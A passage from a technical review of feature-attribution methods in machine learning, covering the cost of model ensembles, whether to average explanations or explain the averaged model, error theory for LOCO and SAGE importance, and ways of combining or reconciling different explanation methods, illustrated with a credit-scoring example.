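### The cost of more models

Turned around, the agreement formula gives the number of networks needed for a target correlation $R$:

$$M = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

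With a similarity of $r = 0.28$, reaching a target of 0.9 takes 24 networks and reaching 0.99 takes 255. With $r = 0.10$, the value implied for SHAP on ResNet18, reaching 0.9 takes about 80.

Training many models may be practical when each is a small credit model. Ley and colleagues ran their experiments on ordinary desktop and laptop processors. It is harder with image networks, and Woerl and colleagues chose Imagenette as a compromise because they had to train so many models. Ye and Farnia, whose input smoothing needs only one network, call averaging over models computationally intensive.

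Adding noise to the weights reduces training but increases the computation needed for each explanation. Bykov and colleagues found that, on a GPU with 100 samples each, NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad for plain gradients and twice as long for Integrated Gradients. Each noisy copy of the network needs a new random number for every weight, and a ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, compared with 150,528 values in a typical input image. Ley and colleagues note that ten networks with 50 perturbations each amount to 500 networks at the time of use. In their HELOC comparison, four networks with 100 perturbations and 50 noisy inputs each required 20,000 gradients per explanation, while a plain average of the four required 200. A lender would have to compute these gradients for every application it refused.

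Ley and colleagues suggest compressing the ensemble into one network, but did not test this. One option is to average the networks' weights after matching up their hidden units. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging mismatched units would not preserve that function.

Another option is distillation, which trains a single new network, the student, to imitate the ensemble's outputs. The theorem of Black and colleagues implies that a student that copies only the labels could have almost any gradients. Copying the scores on noisy inputs should work better, because similar scores on those inputs imply similar smoothed gradients. The student's own seed would still add some variance, which one could measure by distilling the same ensemble with several seeds and comparing the students' attributions.

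## Averaging explanations compared with explaining an averaged model

A lender that has trained twenty credit networks can explain each one and average the attributions, or average the networks' outputs and explain the result as a single model. With some attribution methods, the two procedures give exactly the same scores, so the averaged attribution correctly describes the ensemble model. With others, the scores differ, and for importance measures based on prediction error, the choice of procedure affects how accurate they are.

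### When the two procedures agree

Because gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP are linear in the model, an ensemble model $\bar f$ that averages the outputs of $M$ networks has the attribution

$$\phi(\bar f, x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\phi(f_k, x)$$

For gradients, this follows from the rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Integrated Gradients adds an integral, which is also linear. In SHAP, the value $v(S)$ of a set of known features is an average of model outputs, so the ensemble's $v(S)$ is the mean of its members' values. The Shapley formula is linear in these values. If the ensemble gives its members unequal weights, the average attribution needs the same weights, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out.

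The members must share a baseline or background. Suppose the lender trains each network on a different resample of past borrowers and uses that resample as the network's SHAP background. Alice's scores from each network are then relative to a different set of people, so their mean will generally differ from the ensemble's SHAP scores on a common background.

In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) studied networks that have a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. They proved that, for gradients and Integrated Gradients on ReLU networks, averaging the explanations of sampled networks gives the same result as explaining their mean prediction. This holds at almost every input; the exceptions are inputs where a gradient doesn't exist because a ReLU is just switching on or off. Explaining the mean prediction directly would require holding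 many sampled networks in memory at once, but the equality lets a computer explain one at a time and keep a running average.

### Steps that break the equality

The equality holds only if the attributions explain the same quantity that the ensemble averages. Sarpong and Commey follow the common convention of explaining a class's logit, and they list most attribution methods as linear. But many ensembles average probabilities, including the usual Bayesian average that *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) describes. For these ensembles, the mean of the logit attributions explains a different ensemble, one that averages logits.

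The mean of the networks' logit gradients can differ greatly from the gradient of their mean probability. With two classes, the gradient of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of its logit. Suppose one network gives Alice a 99% probability of default and relies only on her savings, while another gives 60% and relies only on her checking balance. Each logit falls by 1 per unit of its feature. The mean logit gradient is −0.5 for each balance. The gradient of the mean probability is −0.005 for savings and −0.12 for the checking balance, which accounts for 96% of the total magnitude. The confident network's probability barely responds to small changes, so most of the gradient comes from the less confident network.

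An ensemble that averages the two logits and then converts the average to a probability gives Alice a 92% chance of default, compared with 79.5% for one that averages the probabilities. With two classes, this conversion multiplies all the plain gradients by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking. It can change the ranking for Integrated Gradients, where the factor varies along the path, and for SHAP, where it varies between sets of known features. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) defines a version of Shapley values for whole probability distributions. These values are linear in the logarithms of probability ratios, so averaging them explains the 92% ensemble and not the 79.5% one.

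Majority votes discard even more information. Say three of five classifiers approve anyone with enough savings, and the other two approve anyone with a large enough checking balance. For an applicant who has both compared with one who has neither, the average SHAP scores are 0.6 for savings and 0.4 for the checking balance. But the vote depends on savings alone, so its SHAP scores are 1 for savings and 0 for the checking balance.

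A member can also affect the vote without relying on any feature. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) constructs a majority vote of five linear classifiers, one of which always votes yes. That classifier's attribution scores are all zero, but because of its vote, only two of the other four need to vote yes for the ensemble to output yes. Black and colleagues let their networks vote on the label but averaged the networks' gradients, so they explained the mean score for that label and not the vote.

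Processing each member's scores before averaging them can also break the equality. The table shows three cases with invented gradients for savings and the checking balance.

| Step before averaging | Members' gradients | Average after the step | Gradient of the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Scaling each list to sum to 1 | (10, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) |
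| Ranking | (2, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 9) | Savings first | (1.67, 3.67), checking balance first |

In the first row, one output rises with savings and the other falls, so the averaged model ignores savings and the correct score for savings is zero. The average of the absolute values, 1, describes how strongly a typical member responds. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) objects to this kind of cancellation, using an example where scores of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$ average to zero although each has a size of at least $v$. The objection is stronger in that example because the three scores come from different methods applied to one network, so the zero does not describe an averaged model.

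Cancellation also affects summaries over a whole dataset. SHAP users often rank features by their mean absolute score over many applicants. Since the absolute value of a mean is never larger than the mean of the absolute values, averaging these summaries over networks gives every feature at least as much importance as computing the summary for the ensemble model.

### Deploying the ensemble or one member

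An averaged attribution can be right or wrong depending on which model the lender deploys. For example, averaging the attributions of the two networks that rely on different, strongly correlated balances gives each balance half the credit. If the lender scores applicants with the mean of the two outputs, this attribution is exactly right, because changing either balance moves the score half as much as it moves the output of the network that uses it. If the lender uses only the savings network, the attribution is wrong because it gives half the credit to a balance that network doesn't use.

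Insurers have a practical use for the first arrangement. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) averages the claim counts that five networks with different seeds predict for a policyholder. The mean of the networks' SHAP scores would explain this average exactly if each network's scores explained its predicted count. If the scores instead explained the logarithm of the count, a common scale in claims modelling, their mean would explain the geometric mean of the five predictions.

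SHAP scores also provide a partial check on whether an averaged explanation fits the deployed model, because they sum to the explained model's output minus its average output on the background data. Suppose the deployed network gives Alice a default probability of 0.8, the ensemble gives her 0.55, and both average 0.3 on the background data. Her averaged scores then sum to 0.25, when they should sum to 0.5. But matching sums don't prove the scores are right, because two networks can give Alice the same output while weighting her features differently.

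The problem is similar if someone creates the other models only to explain the deployed one. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) starts with a deployed network that classifies disturbances in electrical signals and estimates a distribution of plausible weights around it. If the attribution method is linear, the mean explanation over this distribution describes the average of the plausible networks. It may not describe the deployed network.

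A lender could fix the mismatch by deploying the ensemble. This takes more computation per decision, but Ley and colleagues found that it tends to raise test accuracy. Explanations also agree more between ensembles than between single networks. Some arbitrariness remains because the ensemble's members are a random draw, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that another draw of near-optimal members may give the same person a different prediction.

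### Importance measured by prediction error

Researchers often want to know which features help predict an outcome across a population, as opposed to what moved one person's score. They can measure this by how much the prediction error grows without a feature. Write $R(f)$ for the expected loss of a model $f$, such as its mean squared error. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, trains a second model $f^{-j}$ without feature $j$ and takes the difference:

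$$\psi_j^{\text{LOCO}} = R(f^{-j}) - R(f)$$

LOCO has trouble with redundant features. If savings and checking balances are perfectly correlated, leaving out either one costs nothing, so both get a score of zero even if they are the best predictors in the data. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE, which considers every set of features. The value of a set $S$ is the reduction in error from knowing those features, compared with always predicting the mean:

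$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathbb{E}[f(X)], Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ the true outcome and $f_S$ the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. SAGE puts these values into the Shapley formula, so the scores sum to the model's total reduction in error. If the two identical balances together reduce the error by 1, each gets a score of 0.5.

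This even split requires drawing the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. That distribution is hard to estimate, so the practical algorithm ignores the dependence between features and draws the unknown ones from their overall distribution. Covert and his co-authors note that the scores then depend less on the information in each feature and more on how the model works. In the example, if the model used only savings, savings would get a score of 1 and the checking balance 0.

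Neither LOCO nor SAGE is linear in the model, because the loss is not. Suppose the true outcome is $y = x_1$, and $x_2$ is an irrelevant, independent feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Training produces one of two models with equal probability:

$$f_1 = x_1 + 0.6x_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad f_2 = x_1 - 0.6x_2$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ each have a squared error of 0.36, and a model trained without $x_2$ makes no error. LOCO and SAGE therefore both give $x_2$ a score of −0.36 for each model. Averaging the scores of a thousand such models still gives −0.36. But the average of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is $x_1$, which makes no error, so the importance of $x_2$ for the ensemble model is 0, as it should be. With gradients, averaging the explanations would give the same result as explaining the averaged model, because +0.6 and −0.6 average to 0.

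### The error that averaging scores leaves in place

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, developed a general theory of this effect. They define a feature's true importance $\psi_j^*$ as its importance for the best possible predictor, and a model's excess risk $\mathcal{E}$ as the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that predictor's. For LOCO they show that

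$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_j^* = \mathcal{E}^{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2})$$

where $\mathcal{E}^{-j}$ is the excess risk of the model trained without feature $j$, compared with the best predictor that doesn't use it. The last term comes from using a finite test set and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with the sample size $n$. In the example, $\mathcal{E}^{-j}$ is 0 and $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.36, which gives the error of −0.36.

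Averaging importance scores over models can reduce the random last term, but it only replaces each excess risk with the average excess risk. Earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that excess risk shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Paillard and his co-authors argue that this is unrealistic for neural networks and random forests, which learn more slowly when there are many features.

For any convex loss, an ensemble's excess risk is at most the mean of its members' excess risks. A lower excess risk does not guarantee a more accurate LOCO score, because the score's error is the difference between the excess risks with and without the feature. If the members' excess risk is 0.4 in both cases, the errors cancel and the average of their scores is correct. If ensembling reduces the excess risk to 0.1 with the feature and 0.3 without it, the ensemble's score is wrong by 0.2.

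For squared loss, the gap between the two procedures has a simple form. The error of an averaged model equals the mean error of its members minus their spread $D$, the mean squared distance between their outputs and the average output. Applying this to the models with and without feature $j$ gives

$$\psi_j^{\text{sub}} = \psi_j^{\text{ens}} + D^{-j} - D$$

where $\psi^{\text{sub}}$ is the average of the members' scores and $\psi^{\text{ens}}$ is the score of the ensemble model. The two procedures therefore disagree only if leaving out the feature changes how much the members' predictions disagree.

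Paillard and colleagues go further and derive how much smaller the error becomes. For LOCO with squared loss and $B$ models whose outputs have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$,

$$\psi_j^{\text{ens}} - \psi_j^* = \Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big)\big(\psi_j^{\text{sub}} - \psi_j^*\big) + O_P(n^{-1/2})$$

With ten models and $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 0.55, so an error of 0.20 in the averaged scores becomes 0.11 for the ensemble. At this correlation, the factor stays above 0.5 no matter how many models are added, but it is lower for less correlated models. The same factor appears in the variance formula for averaged attributions, but here it applies to the models' outputs. Under squared loss, excess risk is the squared bias of the predictions plus their variance, and ensembling multiplies only the variance by this factor.

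The result requires the members to come from the same distribution. The proof also assumes, without saying so, that the models with and without the feature have the same squared bias and the same $\rho$. If the biases differ, ensembling doesn't remove that part of the error. Suppose half of the 0.20 came from such a difference. The ensemble's error would then be $0.10 + 0.55 \times 0.10 = 0.155$. (The last line of the proof has a 1 where the first $\rho$ should be, which appears to be a misprint.)

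Paillard and colleagues derive a similar error formula for SAGE, which sums the excess risks over all sets of features. When the practical sampling algorithm is used, the formula assumes that every combination of feature values has a probability density above some positive minimum. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong. It also rules out the perfectly correlated balances that motivated SAGE.

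### Tests on simulated data

To test the theory, Paillard and colleagues trained small neural networks and decision trees on three standard simulated datasets. Each dataset had 20 features, some of them irrelevant, and noise as strong as the signal. They repeated the experiments with 100 random seeds and treated importance values estimated from 100,000 data points as the true values.

With 512 data points, explaining the ensemble of networks gave a lower mean squared error for LOCO on all three datasets than averaging its members' explanations, and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Results for SAGE were similar. The advantage was larger when the members were trained on different resamples of the data than when they differed only in the random choices made during training. Neural networks benefited more than trees when only those random choices differed.

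Averaging the scores sometimes produced less variable estimates than explaining the ensemble. When Paillard and colleagues split the error on one dataset into squared bias and variance, they found that the averaged scores could have lower variance but had a large bias, which made their total error higher. Comparing only the variance of the scores would therefore have favored the less accurate procedure. The ensemble's rankings, however, agreed better across different splits of the data than those from the averaged scores.

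The advantage also appeared with 100 features and larger networks, and with TabICL, a model pretrained to predict on new tables. For TabICL, the scores were more accurate, but both procedures already identified the relevant features almost perfectly.

Conditional feature importance (CFI) showed almost no difference between the procedures. It compares a model's error on the real data with its error after redrawing feature $j$ from its distribution given the other features. In the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, redrawing $x_2$ leaves the squared error at 0.36, so $x_2$ correctly scores 0 under both models. The excess risk appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The remainder depends only linearly on the model's error, so averaging before or after the calculation makes little difference. The same was true of permutation importance, which instead shuffles the feature across the dataset.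 Ensembles predicted much better, but their importance scores were hardly more accurate.

### Cancer genes and blood proteins

The true importance of each feature is rarely known in real data. Paillard and colleagues used gene expression data from 572 breast cancer patients and tried to identify which of 50 genes help distinguish four subtypes of the disease. Earlier research had linked ten of the genes to the subtypes. The researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 across patients so that those genes carried no information about the subtypes.

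They trained ensembles of ten neural networks and ensembles of ten logistic regressions, and repeated ten-fold cross-validation with ten seeds. For both, the ensemble's LOCO scores recovered the ten known genes faster than the average of the individual models' scores did, especially near the top of the ranking. The classifiers used cross-entropy loss, so this result supports the method beyond the squared-error setting of the 0.55 calculation.

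The largest application predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people in the UK Biobank. Of the 2,922 proteins in the data, the models used the 50 with the strongest linear association with body mass index. The ensemble combined ten boosted-tree models, each trained on a resample of the data. It explained 62% of the variance in body mass index ($R^2 = 0.62$), while its members explained 54% on average, so the average member's squared error was about 21% larger than the ensemble's.

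Both procedures gave high LOCO scores to proteins with well-known links to obesity, such as leptin, which regulates appetite. They differed on IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins related to insulin levels and fat mass. Both were important according to the ensemble's scores, but averaging the explanations gave them scores with error bars that largely overlapped zero. The ensemble's result is biologically plausible, but it can't be checked because the proteins' true importance is unknown.

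The comparison may also favor the ensemble. Its members had learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and maximum tree depths from 5 to 30, so some may have been much worse than others. A researcher averaging scores would normally discard poor models first, as methods based on the Rashomon set do. The varied settings also mean that the members did not come from one distribution in the sense the factor requires.

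### Where the result applies

Paillard and colleagues limit their claim to importance measures with a well-defined true value in the population. This excludes gradient-based attributions, and they confirm that both procedures give identical scores for Integrated Gradients. Even for LOCO, their theory supports explaining the ensemble only while excess risk is the main source of error. If excess risk shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the theory does not determine which procedure is better.

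The right choice also depends on what the attribution is meant to estimate. A biologist looking for proteins related to obesity wants each protein's importance for the best possible predictor, and a model's excess risk adds error to that estimate. An auditor of a single deployed model wants to know which features help or harm that model's predictions. If the lender had deployed $f_1$, the score of −0.36 for $x_2$ would correctly show that the model loses accuracy by using an irrelevant feature, while the ensemble's score of 0 would hide this.

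The experiments cover only tabular data, where a column such as leptin concentration means the same thing for every person, so its importance across a population is well defined. A pixel in the corner of a photograph can show something different in each image. Paillard and colleagues argue that images and time series would first need a representation whose features have a consistent meaning.

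## Combining different explanation methods

For a single fixed network, an analyst can explain Alice's refusal with gradients, SHAP, LIME or occlusion, which blanks out one feature at a time and records the change in the output. The resulting attributions often differ. Averaging them gives a single list, but the methods may be measuring different things about the network. This differs from averaging over retrained models, where one method measures the same thing about each model.

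### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attributions. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs.

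The researchers then compared six methods on tabular, text and image data. On COMPAS, a dataset with seven features about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

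Too little sampling can also make methods disagree. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found that the number of samples needed for a stable explanation varies between networks that differ only in their initial weights. On a breast cancer dataset, the average distance between two KernelSHAP runs was about 83,000 with 25 samples, a default setting in popular software, and 0.21 with 125. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the scores to settle, so too little sampling probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

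In a second study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements involving it, and gradient times input in 7% of those involving it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. The paper's headline figure, that 86% resolve disagreements arbitrarily or don't know how to, comes from only 14 people. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two measured fidelity to the model.

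### Normalising and averaging

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, proposed combining several explanation methods instead of choosing one. They scale each saliency map so that its scores sum to 1, then average the maps pixel by pixel. A variant also divides each pixel's average by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, which lowers the scores of pixels where the methods disagree.

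The way scores are scaled before averaging can change which feature ranks first. Suppose one method scores Alice's savings, loan duration and age at 5, 4 and 4, and another scores them at 2, 3 and 0. If each list is scaled to sum to 1, the averages are 0.39, 0.45 and 0.15, so loan duration ranks first. Min–max scaling, which sets the lowest score in each list to 0 and the highest to 1, gives averages of 0.83, 0.5 and 0, so savings ranks first.

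*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) averaged SHAP and LIME scores for a credit model after min–max scaling. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but with only 17 features, two random top-ten lists would share about six. The Kendall correlation between the two methods' feature orderings was 0.43, not significantly different from zero. The averaged order may therefore depend a good deal on the scaling. *MESD* (2026) instead lets users weight each method by its presumed reliability, and *WISCA* (2025) gives more weight to explanations of confident predictions.

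### The case for the mean

Assume that a true explanation $e^*$ exists and that each of $J$ methods returns $e^*$ plus an error. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and expected squared size $v$, the mean explanation $\bar e$ has an expected squared error of $v/J$. Rieger and Hansen avoid assuming independence by applying an identity for averaged predictions under squared loss, in which the error of the mean equals the average error minus the spread of the explanations around their mean. The mean therefore can't do worse than the average method, but it can do worse than the best one. For example, if one of two methods is exactly right and the other has a squared error of 1, the mean has a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the average of 0.5 but higher than the correct method's error of 0.

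The identity also holds when $e^*$ is replaced with any other list, even random numbers, so it isn't evidence that the methods share a target.

Rieger and Hansen tested the mean of the explanations from five methods on five ImageNet networks. They replaced image regions with an uninformative baseline, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the network's output fell. The mean beat the best single method by 0.5 to 3.3 points on four networks and tied on the fifth. On handwritten digits, the mean was about as good as the best methods.

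Following Dombrowski and colleagues, they also attacked the maps to make them resemble another image's map. The attack raised the correlation with the target map by 0.54 for a mean of three methods, and by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. To control the mean, an attacker has to change several different maps at once.

### Choosing weights for a purpose

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, start from a property the user wants, such as low sensitivity to changes in the input. They prove that a weighted average of methods is at most as sensitive as the weighted average of their sensitivities. They infer that the best choice puts all the weight on the least sensitive method, but this need not be true because changes in the methods' scores can cancel. If a small change in the input raises a feature's score by 1 under one method and lowers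 it by 1 under another, the mean score stays the same.

The paper's main method for reducing sensitivity instead explains Alice's refusal by averaging the SHAP scores of the people in the data most similar to her, with more weight on closer neighbours. Average sensitivity fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on the Adult census data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records. The averaged explanation describes how the model treats people like Alice, so it could miss whatever was unusual about her application. The paper's faithfulness comparison does not include this method.

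The other property they consider is complexity, the entropy of the features' shares $p_i$ of the total absolute score:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

An explanation's complexity is zero when one feature has all the credit. Averaging explanations can raise complexity. For example, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have zero complexity, but their mean $(-0.5, 0.5)$ has the highest complexity possible with two features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore search for simpler combinations. One of their algorithms repeatedly takes pairs of explanations and finds the simplest point on the line between them. For one handwritten digit, it produced an explanation with a complexity of 3.21, compared with 3.69 for the best single method.

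Entropy is concave, so a mixture of two lists of positive scores is never simpler than the simpler of the two. The algorithm can produce an explanation simpler than both only by cancelling the scores of features that one method scores as positive and the other as negative. An applicant might particularly want to know about those features.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose new weights for every prediction. They handle any quality measure of the form

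$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\gamma_1\phi - \gamma_2\|^2$$

where $\gamma_1$ extracts something from the attribution $\phi$ and $\gamma_2$ is the desired answer. For infidelity, $\gamma_1$ is a random perturbation and $\gamma_2$ is the resulting change in the output. For sensitivity, $\gamma_1$ leaves the attribution unchanged and $\gamma_2$ is the attribution at a nearby input. Finding the best non-negative weights that sum to 1 is then a quadratic problem that standard software solves quickly.

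They used 500 ImageNet images, fitting the weights on 50 perturbations per image and testing them on 200 new ones. The table shows results for a ResNet18, and lower values are better. Each row combines a different set of seven methods.

| Measure | Best single method | Plain mean | Optimised for sensitivity | Optimised for infidelity | Optimised for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.471 | 0.427 |
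| Infidelity | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.956 | 2.595 | 2.729 |

The plain mean of the explanation methods had higher infidelity than the best single method on all five networks tested, and higher average sensitivity on four of them. Optimised weights did better, partly because they can always put all the weight on one method. Choosing weights to minimise sensitivity alone gave slightly worse infidelity than the plain mean.

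A user who cares only about infidelity could instead fit every score directly by regression. Without further assumptions, that takes at least as many perturbations as there are features, which is a lot for an image. Fitting seven weights takes far fewer. However, the weights often varied between images over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Two maps from the same procedure may therefore be mixtures of quite different methods, which makes them hard to compare.

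### Different targets

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all approximate the model $f$ near an input $x$ with a simple model $g$, usually linear:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

The methods differ in the noise $\xi$, which determines the altered inputs, and in the loss $\ell$, which determines what $g$ must match.

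| Methods | Altered inputs | What $g$ must match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | $x$ plus Gaussian noise, vanishingly small for the plain gradient | Slopes |
| C-LIME | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | $x$ scaled towards zero, only slightly for gradient × input | Slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | $x$ with some features set to zero | Outputs |

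These choices matter even for a linear model. For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at $x = (1, 4)$, the gradient is $(2, 1)$, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP with a zero baseline give $(2, 4)$. Both results are correct. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit of each feature, and the other two methods give each feature's contribution relative to zero. Scaled to sum to 1 and averaged, the results become $(0.5, 0.5)$, which measures neither quantity. This difference between methods also explains why Krishna and colleagues found that methods with similar altered inputs agreed on COMPAS.

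Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation approximates the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the best simple model. In their tests on a life expectancy network, the gradient and SmoothGrad identified unimportant features best when the test added noise, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when it set features to zero. A combined explanation's score therefore depends on how the test alters the input.

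A small change to the argument for averaging takes this into account. Let method $j$ have its own target $t_j$, with independent errors of expected squared size $v$ around it, and let $\bar t$ be the mean of the targets. For a user who wants $t$, the mean explanation has an expected squared error of

$$\|\bar t - t\|^2 + \frac{v}{J}$$

Adding methods shrinks the second term but not necessarily the first. The mean is more accurate than a single method that targets $t$ only if $\|\bar t - t\|^2 < v(1 - 1/J)$, that is, if the targets are close together compared with the size of the errors.

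The original argument holds when the methods estimate the same quantity. Two Shapley estimators with the same background do, and so do SmoothGrad and C-LIME with the same noise, because they converge to the same limit. The argument is much weaker for gradients and SHAP. The framework does not cover Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that blocks negative signals, although Rieger and Hansen include both in their average. Methods combined with optimised weights don't need a shared target, because the user specifies one through the quality measure.

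Some explanation methods try to compute different kinds of objects. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of features sufficient to determine a prediction. If a model approves anyone with savings or a guarantor, an applicant with both has a Shapley value of one half for each. Either feature alone is sufficient for approval, so there are two correct minimal subsets.

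### Voting on image patches

Ranks avoid the scaling problem, at the cost of ignoring how far apart the scores are. Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, combined rankings to find the 20 most influential patches of an image, each 14 by 14 pixels. They applied ten attribution methods to two network architectures on ImageNet and three medical datasets, and compared simple averaging with four voting rules:

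- The Borda count gives each patch points for its place in each ranking.
- Reciprocal rank fusion does the same but gives much more weight to the top places.
- Kemeny–Young picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the methods.
- The Schulze method compares patches in pairs and follows chains of majority wins.

The theory behind such rules assumes that each method's ranking $\pi$ is an independent, noisy copy of a true ranking $\pi^*$, with larger errors exponentially less likely:

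$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp[-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)]$$

If $d$ counts pairwise disagreements, the Kemeny–Young ranking is the most likely $\pi^*$, because multiplying these probabilities adds up the distances, and the Kemeny–Young ranking minimizes that sum. Xu and colleagues ran each vote with all ten methods and again with only a top-ranked subset whose distances from the combined ranking fitted this noise model.

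They tested the result by masking the chosen patches. Lower accuracy and fewer unchanged predictions mean the patches mattered more. (The paper defines the second measure as the share of predictions that change, but lower values are better in its table, which fits the share that stay the same.) The table gives results for ResNet-18, with ranges over the four voting rules.

| Explanation | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet unchanged | Skin image accuracy | Skin image unchanged |
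|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Votes, all methods | 0.35–0.39 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.58–0.66 |
| Votes, filtered methods | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.48–0.49 | 0.54–0.57 |

Simple averaging did worse than the best single method on all four measures, and voting with all ten methods usually did no better than the best one. Filtered votes did better than the best single method on three measures but worse on unchanged ImageNet predictions. On skin images, their accuracy measure was also less stable under salt-and-pepper noise, changing by 0.066 to 0.099, compared with 0.033 for the best single method.

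Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to the noise model. But the filter also removes methods, and dropping weak ones might have helped regardless of how well the rest fitted the model. A vote among the same number of top methods that did not fit the model would separate the two effects. The fit test uses the combined ranking because the true ranking is unknown, so methods that make the same mistakes can pass. The filter may work partly by keeping methods with similar targets.

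In a separate experiment, combining explanations of models trained on disjoint data worked about as well as combining explanations of models trained on the same data, so independence between the models hardly mattered. This result may not apply to combining ten methods on one network, because their explanations remain dependent.

### Training a model so that explainers agree

Another approach changes the model instead of combining its explanations. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train a network to minimise

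$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,[\mu s + (1-\mu)p]$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction loss, and $s$ and $p$ are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the network's plain gradients and its Integrated Gradients. (The printed formula has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement.) Larger values of $\lambda$ put more weight on agreement.

On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that both methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell (by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset) but stayed above that of a linear model.

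Agreement between explanations is worthless if the network has learned to make them uninformative, so Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this by adding random features to the data. On the electricity data, LIME put a random feature in its top five for 11.8% of predictions from ordinary networks and 9.1% from networks trained for agreement. Random rankings would do so more than 98% of the time. This rules out explanations that ignore the model completely, but it doesn't test whether the explanations rank the useful features correctly.

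Training for agreement also made the networks more linear. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect on linearity but barely improved agreement. This may be because gradients and Integrated Gradients differ by a factor of the input even in the linear example.

Training a model so that its explanations agree can work by making the deployed model simpler, which averaging the explanations does not do. But a lender that trains for agreement can no longer treat that agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are right, so it needs a separate test of faithfulness.

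## Summaries that report disagreement between models

An averaged attribution does not show whether the individual models' attributions agreed. Some methods keep this information by reporting an incomplete ranking, a range or a distribution instead of a mean. They usually start from the Rashomon set, the models of a given kind that predict nearly as well as the best one, so their results depend on which models it includes.

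### Rankings that every good model accepts

Laberge and colleagues rank one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set agrees. Suppose three equally accurate networks give Alice, the refused borrower, the following scores, all of which count towards refusal.

| | Savings | Checking balance | Loan duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Network B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
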